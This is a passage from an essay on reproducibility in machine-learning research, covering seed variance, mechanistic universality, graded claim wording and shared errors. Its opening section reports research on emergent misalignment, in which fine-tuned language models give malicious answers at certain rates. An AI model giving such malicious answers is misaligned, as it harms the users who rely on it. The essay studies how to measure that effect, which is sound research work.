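A single fine-tuned model also behaves differently from one answer to the next. The strongest case, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected. Whether a model "shows" emergent misalignment therefore depends on which questions it gets, how many answers the researcher collects and what rate counts. In the comments on the post, one reader said they had fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same data, asked each question five times and found no misalignment. Someone replied that another model, Qwen-Coder, gives misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. At that rate, there is a 77% chance that none of five answers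 to a question will be misaligned.

Another reader got one strikingly malicious answer from Llama 3.3, then asked the same question 1,000 more times without seeing another. The first answer proves that the model can give such an answer, but the next 1,000 put the rate for that question below about 0.3%.

*Nature* later accepted a paper on the effect. According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that the set of questions was small. The authors replied that their main contribution was to point out that emergent misalignment exists, and that its exact size was less important because it varies with the model and the question. This is a good defence of an existence claim, especially since they had also trained control models. For example, models trained on number sequences with evil associations became misaligned, but models trained on ordinary number sequences did not.

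The team had also preregistered a second set of questions, committing to them before seeing the answers, to show that the effect was not an artefact of the eight they had selected. The effect also appeared on these questions but was much weaker, so selection had inflated its size but had not created it. One referee noted that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most about 3% of the preregistered questions.

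Other groups then found emergent misalignment in models from several developers after training on bad medical, legal and financial advice. Because these studies changed the data and the model as well as the seed, they are better evidence that the effect is general than many repeats of the original recipe would be. They do not show how common the effect is with any one recipe.

There is less evidence on whether the internal changes are the same each time. In an informal check, a researcher used one fine-tune each of Llama and Qwen to identify ten features per model that seemed related to misalignment. The researcher then fine-tuned both models with three seeds and listed the 200 features that changed most in each run. For Llama, 145 features appeared on all three lists, including all of the original ten. For Qwen, 158 features appeared on all three lists, but only five of the original ten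 did, and nine of the ten appeared on at least two. Most of the listed features were therefore the same across runs, but an explanation based on one of Qwen's ten had an even chance of relying on a feature that was missing from at least one list. All the fine-tunes of each model started from the same trained weights, so the check cannot show what would happen if someone trained the whole model again.

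### Do networks learn the same mechanism every time?

Claims about mechanisms often come from laborious analysis of a single network. Researchers who do this work often hope for *universality*, meaning that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal parts. They have tested the idea most thoroughly on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock.

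*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways small transformers seemed to do this. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle.

- In the *Clock* procedure, the network adds the angles of the two inputs and reads the answer off the resulting position. This requires multiplication, because cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b.
- In the *Pizza* procedure, the network takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is, much like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices. This doesn't require multiplication, but it works badly when the inputs are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre.

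A network's outputs can show which procedure it uses, because its confidence in the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are with Pizza but not with Clock. Networks with ordinary attention looked like Clocks, while those with attention fixed at a constant value looked like Pizzas. When the team varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks switched from one procedure to the other fairly sharply.

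Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by the paper's strict measure, while others used lines or more complicated curves. With two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Each run had its own seed and attention strength, and sometimes its own width, so these figures do not show how often a single recipe produces circles.

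*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues among them. The results may differ partly because the definitions do. A network can show a recognisable circle and still fail a test that requires its four main directions of variation to be almost perfect waves. Readers would therefore get opposite impressions of similar networks depending on whether they saw only "robust" or only "34%".

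Later work also disputed that there are two procedures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. One of its experiments trained ten networks at each combination of settings, and a combination passed only if all ten stayed perfectly accurate in a test of the proposed explanation. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied 703 trained networks, or 703 of each of four designs according to the appendix. They analysed groups of units that respond to the same frequency rather than single units. They found that the first layer arranged the inputs in the same flat disc in both supposed Clocks and supposed Pizzas, including two trained networks that Zhong's team had published, one of each kind. They concluded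 that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

Their fourth design, which receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together, learned a doughnut-shaped surface. They still count this as the same family, because flattening it in the right way gives the disc. So whether these networks learn "the same" mechanism depends on how broadly one defines "the same".

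Research on group operations, a broader class of tasks that includes modular addition, followed a similar course. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Matrices can represent these reorderings, so that multiplying two matrices combines the reorderings they represent, and several different sets of matrices work. They concluded that the networks learned such matrices and multiplied them, and reported the same general algorithm for seven groups, with four seeds each.

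But the matrices that networks learned varied between seeds. Across 50 runs on the five-object task, most networks learned two sets of matrices, usually the same two, while others learned more or different ones. One set never appeared, which puts its prevalence below about 6%. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality (one family of solutions) and against strong universality (the same solution every time). They warn that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand how others behave.

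Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, then repeated the setup with 128 networks on five objects and 100 on six, but found no evidence of matrix multiplication apart from a trivial one-dimensional case. Instead, units sorted the reorderings into classes, such as all those that put object 1 in fifth place, and the network identified the answer from the classes it belonged to. When the team removed every unit that did not sort in this way, 126 of the 128 networks lost no accuracy, and the other two fell to 98% and 99%. The team also correctly predicted that a particular change to the units would help the network, although the matrix account gave no reason to try it.

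Most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts. Runs with extra seeds had shown that certain regularities kept appearing, but choosing between the accounts required experiments designed to tell them apart. Stander and colleagues advise treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until researchers have run such tests.

Even comparing two networks involves a choice. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds that networks trained with different seeds have the same features, but the features point in different directions in each network and match only after a single rotation lines them all up. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) describes networks trained so that their working parts are easy to see on a diagram. For modular addition, changing the initial weights by about a millionth gave a visibly different final network, although some motifs recurred across seeds. Chanin's audit cites a finding by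 Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of an autoencoder's features reappear after retraining on the same data.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns that scientists who find a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease should not treat the circuit as a definitive account of the disease until it has turned up consistently with other initial weights.

### A graded standard

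Authors can match their wording to the evidence even with fewer than 29 runs. The grades below use the bounds above, and the cut-offs of 50% and 90% are conventions.

| Grade | Evidence | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Seen once | One run, after checks for bugs and scoring errors | "In one run, the network did this." |
| Seen in *k* of *n* | A count of every run, with development runs marked | "Four of five runs did this." |
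| Typical | A definition written down in advance, fresh seeds, every run reported, and a lower bound above 50% (5 of 5, 7 of 8 or 9 of 11) | "Most runs of this recipe do this." |
| Established | The same conditions with a lower bound of at least 90% (29 of 29 or 45 of 46), and tests that could have contradicted the interpretation | "This recipe reliably does this." |

The definition of the pattern has to be precise enough for someone else to sort the runs and get the same count. It should state the measure, the threshold, the point in training and how crashed runs are treated. A label such as "acquired the ability" needs particular care because it can change when the same model is retested. If the pattern is an ordering, the unit to count is the whole ranking in one set of runs, and if it is the sign of an effect, the unit is one pair of runs.

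Fresh seeds matter here for the same reason as in tuning. A simple safeguard is to choose the seeds by a rule, such as taking the next ten whole numbers, and to decide in advance how many to run. Reporting every run prevents a researcher from discarding failures as "bad seeds".

These conditions matter less when the count is very large. Stander's team noticed the sorting pattern in the activations of their own networks, so not all of their seeds were fresh. But the pattern appeared in 126 of 128 seeds, which gives a lower bound of 95% on how often it occurs, and leaving out the few networks that suggested the idea would barely change that bound. Together with the team's further tests, this result is close to the *established* grade for that recipe.

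A single run can establish that "fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model malicious" if the controls rule out other causes. "Fine-tuning on insecure code makes models malicious" needs more evidence because it is a claim about typical results. When the question is whether an average effect is positive or negative and the researcher has the actual scores, a confidence interval for the difference is usually more efficient than counting the seeds that show the effect. The count still shows how often the effect goes the other way.

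### Checklists and preregistration

Existing checks cover parts of this standard. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced an author checklist that asked whether a paper reports error bars, for example from repeated runs with different seeds. Authors could answer no and explain why. This question suits scores in a table but is less useful for a claim like "the network uses the Clock procedure", which has no error bar and needs a count of the runs that show it.

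*Nature* asks its referees to check that figure legends define every error bar, and to comment on the statistical tests. In the *Peer Review File*, referees asked for those definitions, exact sample sizes and confidence intervals. They also wanted more questions, a better automatic judge, lower sampling temperatures and fine-tuning on other kinds of data, but none asked for repeat runs with other seeds.

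Preregistration comes closer to the standard. In medicine and psychology, researchers often file their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data, so they can't adjust either one to the results. The emergent-misalignment team did this for its second set of questions. That guarded against a lucky choice of questions, but guarding against a lucky fine-tune takes repeated runs with new seeds. The automated robotics system described earlier applies the idea of preregistration when it records its predictions.

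A preregistration's time stamp offers less protection when an experiment takes five minutes than when it takes five years, because a researcher could train a small network 50 times in an afternoon, choose the pattern that held up best and then "preregister" it. Having someone else supply the seed rule after registration would close this gap, because she could not have deliberately tried those seeds beforehand.

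### Arbitrary thresholds and buried findings

Five paired wins give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, but the sixth run shouldn't completely change anyone's opinion of a method. The 50% and 90% cutoffs for the labels are just as arbitrary, which is a good reason to print the count next to each label. Readers who see "nine of ten runs" can apply any threshold, which they can't do if they see only "robust".

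Real patterns can also fail to meet the thresholds. If a pattern appears in 95% of runs, a researcher who trains 29 networks has only a 23% chance of seeing it in all of them. If it appears in 80% of runs, five runs will all show it only about a third of the time. Missing a threshold is therefore weak evidence against a pattern, which is more fairly described as "not yet shown to be typical" than as "not typical".

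A more serious worry is that strict standards would delay or prevent the publication of early findings. Emergent misalignment surprised experienced researchers, and within months other groups had reproduced it, found internal features behind it and tested ways to reduce it. Requiring the first report to meet the top grade before publication would have delayed this follow-up work. The delay might have been short in this case, since *Open problems in emergent misalignment* puts the price of one GPT-4o fine-tune at about $32, or roughly $930 for 29. If a model takes weeks to train, the finding could remain unpublished because the extra runs are never done.

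But authors can still publish under these grades, which only restrict how they word their claims. "We saw this in one model, and here is how to look for it" would have been enough to start the follow-up work. However, if reviewers and readers reward "we show that networks do this" over "one of our networks did this", careful authors lose out to bolder ones with the same evidence. Authors can't fix that on their own, so referees would have to ask how many networks showed the pattern and accept a small number when the finding is new.

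## What more seeds cannot settle

Counting runs shows how often a pattern appears, but the usual explanation for the pattern can be wrong even if it appears in every run. In *Memory or a Clock?* (October 2026), Rodrigo Reveron-Fonseca followed one result from a three-seed pilot to a set of controls. The result replicated almost perfectly, but its obvious explanation was mostly wrong.

In the study, an agent moves around a small grid, sees only part of it, and has 32 steps to complete a task. Reveron-Fonseca compared an LSTM network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next and so can remember what it has seen, with an MLP, which reacts only to its current view. Memory ought to help when part of the grid is hidden, and in the pilot the LSTM's success rate was 17 to 42 points higher than the MLP's.

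With 30 paired seeds, the LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes and the MLP in 58.9%. The gap was 25.1 points, with a 95% interval from 20.8 to 29.5, and the LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on one. Three of the 30 seeds came from the pilot and reproduced its weights exactly, so only 27 were new. Without those three, the gap would still be at least 24 points.

### Seeds, maps and repeated tests

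The study splits the result of each episode into five parts:

success = average + seed + map + (seed × map) + noise

The seed part is how much better or worse one trained agent is than the others across all maps, and the map part is how easy a map is for every agent. The seed × map part covers agents that happen to suit particular maps. The last part is evaluation noise, which arises here because agents choose actions partly at random. Reveron-Fonseca estimated the parts by testing every trained agent three more times on the same 64 maps.

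If every run plays the same *M* maps *R* times, the variance between runs is

σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map)/M + σ²(noise)/(M·R)

For the MLP, with one test on 64 maps, this gives:

| Source | Variance per episode | Contribution to the variance between runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 58% |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 0.0003 | 5% |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 | 37% |
| Map | 0.0911 | None, because all runs share the maps | – |

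Evaluation noise accounts for 16% of the variance in the LSTM's final success and 25% of the variance in the paired gap. Most of the variance therefore comes from real differences between trained agents, which only more seeds can average out. Detecting a 10-point gap takes 11 paired seeds if each run is tested once, and testing each run three times only reduces this to 9.

The study also gave each run a yes-or-no verdict on whether it had "acquired" the task, based on its scores during training. 26 of the 30 LSTM runs acquired the task, and none of the MLP runs did. But when Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved LSTM agents with new random actions, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30. A few lucky episodes can change the verdict for any run near the cut-off, and 76% of the variance in the verdict was evaluation noise. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task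 would take 93 seeds, or 46 with three tests per run. The difference between 26 and 0 is far too large for this to matter, but ten seeds would be far too few for a typical comparison of two similar methods.

These shares don't carry over to other experiments. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* split the variance in its computer-operating models' scores in a similar way, using three independent draws of training data with eight seeds each. Retesting a saved model always gave the same score, so evaluation noise was zero. The training seed explained at most 10% of the variance in each of three settings. Most of the rest came from the draw of training data and from variation that the split could not assign to a source. Three draws are too few to measure the data's share precisely.

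### More maps instead of more seeds

For a claim about new maps of the same kind, the error variance also includes σ²(map)/M, which comes from the shared test set and does not shrink with more seeds. For the MLP, this term alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.0911/64), or 3.8 points. Even with unlimited seeds, the 95% interval for its success on new maps would therefore extend more than 7 points either side. Narrowing that to 5 points would take at least 140 maps. For the gap between the two networks, an interval of ±5 points takes 21 seeds on the fixed maps and 178 seeds if the claim covers new ones.

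Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) give the example of a study in which participants see a few nouns and a few verbs. Researchers might find that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", then announce a finding about nouns and verbs. Adding participants makes the estimated response to those six words more precise, but it doesn't add any words. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, allowing for those differences reduced the standardised effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants made the usual analysis, which ignores those differences, more overconfident.

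Westfall and colleagues recommend using many stimuli or giving different participants different ones. The equivalent here would be a new set of maps for every pair of runs.

### Giving the memory-free network a clock

The LSTM differed from the MLP in more than memory. It had 3.9 times as many weights, and it could use its internal state to count steps. Counting matters because the reward for success falls with time, from 0.89 at step 4 to 0.21 at step 28. The training algorithm predicts the reward still to come and uses that prediction to measure whether an action went better than expected. If the network can't distinguish early steps from late ones, it has to make the same prediction whenever it sees the same view, which will be too low early and too high late.

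Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) had described this problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump and earn one point. After the jump, it loses a point at every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that doesn't know the time can't learn this because every step before the jump looks the same, so the best it can do is never jump.

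Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained more networks, some of which received the step number as an extra input. The main networks used 20 new seeds, and the others used 10 of those seeds. Each run's best saved version, rather than its last, played 64 new test maps that stayed sealed until the analysis plan was final.

| Network | Told the time? | Success on new maps | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 95.0% | 20 |
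| Memory-free, same size as the LSTM | Yes | 91.7% | 20 |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | No | 67.0% | 20 |
| Memory-free, same size as the LSTM | No | 65.1% | 10 |
| Memory-free, small | No | 61.9% | 10 |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | Yes | 91.5% | 10 |
| Memory-free, small | Yes | 90.7% | 10 |

A network with no memory came within 3.3 points of the LSTM when it received the time as an input. Without that input, the small memory-free network was 34 points behind the LSTM on the ten seeds these networks shared. The study attributes 78% of that gap to the time input, 9% to network size and 13% to whatever else the LSTM does.

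### Which comparisons came first

Before any of these runs, Reveron-Fonseca wrote down the main comparisons and how large each difference had to be, but did not register them publicly. The first prediction was that the LSTM would beat the same-sized memory-free network with a clock by at least 15 points. The actual difference was 3.3 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.0, which is probably not zero (p = 0.041 after correction for multiple tests) but is far below the prediction. The second prediction was that erasing the LSTM's state would lower its performance by at least 15 points. Performance fell by 28.0 points, and the intact LSTM did better on all 20 seeds. A third comparison, on a version of the task with the whole grid visible, never took place.

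These planned comparisons show that the LSTM needs its state and that a memory-free network can nearly match it. They don't show that the clock made the difference, because the network in the first comparison was also larger than the original MLP. The conclusion about the clock depends on exploratory runs. Reveron-Fonseca added the same-sized network without a clock after an interim look at the results, and the last two rows of the table after the main result.

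The clock added between 24 and 29 points to each of three networks, and it helped on all ten seeds for each one. Exploratory results deserve some suspicion, but selection is unlikely to have caused effects this large. The effect of size is less certain, at 3.2 points with an interval from −0.4 to 5.8.

The study also concludes that the LSTM uses its state largely as a clock. A linear formula could predict the step number from a trained LSTM's state, explaining 84% of the variation. It explained 52% even for an untrained LSTM, because the state drifts as inputs arrive. These results show that the state contains information about the step number, but not that the network uses it. Adding a clock to the LSTM with an erased state restored 24 of the 28 lost points. This is stronger evidence, but it shows only that a clock is enough for good performance, and the LSTM might reach the same level in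 another way.

It is also unclear why the clock helps. It could improve predictions of future reward, as Pardo and colleagues would expect. It could also let a memory-free agent follow a timetable, such as searching one side of the grid for ten steps and then the other. Giving the time only to the part of the network that predicts reward would help separate these possibilities. So would using a reward that doesn't depend on time, which the study did not try. All of its results come from one task, one learning algorithm and networks with at most about 11,500 weights, so they don't show that memory is unimportant elsewhere.

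### Why thirty more seeds would not have helped

The original finding is still true. This LSTM beats this small MLP on this task, and anyone who repeats the comparison will very probably see it. The controls changed the explanation, which more runs of the same two networks could never have done. Suppose a researcher is weighing two explanations, memory and timekeeping. After *n* independent runs with the same outcome,

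new odds = old odds × [ P(outcome if memory) / P(outcome if timekeeping) ]ⁿ

Both explanations predict that the LSTM will win by about the same margin, so the ratio in brackets is about 1 whether there are thirty runs or three thousand.

The control has a ratio far from 1. If memory explained the gap, a memory-free network with a clock should have stayed near 65%, and if timekeeping explained it, the network should have come close to 95%. The study's intervals imply that single runs of these networks vary by about 4 points, so a difference of about 12 points between two single runs would be significant. The actual difference was 27 points. The researcher would probably have learned more about the explanation from one run with the clock and one without than from all 30 pairs.

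### An error that every run shares

In a thought experiment, the researcher with two text classifiers has a bug in her code that cuts off the end of each text before it reaches network B, which lowers B's score by three points. Otherwise the two recipes are equally good, and their seed noise is 1.1 points. She has about an even chance of finding a significant advantage for A with one run of each, and is almost certain to find one with ten. As she adds seeds, her confidence interval narrows around three points instead of zero.

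Her result would also replicate in any laboratory that reused her code. It would pass every test of seed noise in the earlier sections, because A does score higher than B in this program, even though A does not have the better architecture.

The US National Academies report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) likewise warns that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct. *Replication and replicability as epistemic opportunity for the humanities*, which discusses an attempt to replicate a study of a Rembrandt attribution, explains that repeating a study also repeats its design flaws.

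Pardo and colleagues describe a common mistake in reinforcement learning, which is to treat the end of a training episode as the end of the task. A robot that is supposed to keep walking then learns as if no reward could follow the time limit. Every seed learns from the same wrong target. After they corrected the mistake, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

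Runs can agree perfectly because they share the same error. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) studies how to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. One approach is to restore a saved copy of the agent's situation and let it continue, which works only if the copy behaves as the original would have. Five restored copies agreed with each other in all 24 test situations, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 under one setting and 20 under another. The copies all shared the same wrong position in the sequence of random numbers. Comparing them with a separately executed original revealed this error, which comparing them with each other could not.

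A shared error does less harm if it affects both sides of a comparison equally. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) estimates how much less training data a network needs when a problem's symmetry is built into it. Its first version did not reset the random number generator before creating each network. Fixing this changed one entry from 50 to 200 for all five models. This fourfold error cancelled exactly in the comparison between models, but it would have misled anyone who used the entry by itself. Smaller changes elsewhere moved the main result from 1.21 to 1.28.

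### Poorly tuned rivals and leaked questions

A replicable result can mislead even when the code has no bugs. AdamW is the standard optimiser for training language models, and many papers have reported faster alternatives. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and found that tuning them all carefully removed most of the apparent advantages. The best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW on models with 1.2 billion weights. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) found something similar for another kind of generative model: nothing beat a well-tuned AdamW on two of its four tasks, although two alternatives were clearly better on one of the others. An optimiser can beat a badly tuned rival with every seed, so more seeds would only have confirmed the original claims.

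*Perspectives on scientific error* warns that too much direct replication can produce "precise but wrong answers" and recommends triangulation, which means studying a question using several methods that have different weaknesses. For the text classifiers, someone else could rewrite the code from a written description, tune B as carefully as A, and test both on other texts.

Even with a good control, the explanation for a result can be disputed. In 2025, several groups found that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the effect on the MATH-500 test and suspected that the model had already been trained on the questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared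 with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1. On a newer test, neither model completed any problem word for word. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards still helped, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions, not general mathematical skill, explain the effect. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts that leakage is a valid concern but argues that skill is the explanation, since models can also do well on tasks with no sign of leakage. The leakage on MATH-500 is well documented, but the arithmetic test can't rule out skill, because its long calculations are not only new but also need a different kind of skill from MATH-500. A better control would be to train a model with random rewards and test it on newly written problems of the same type and difficulty as MATH-500.
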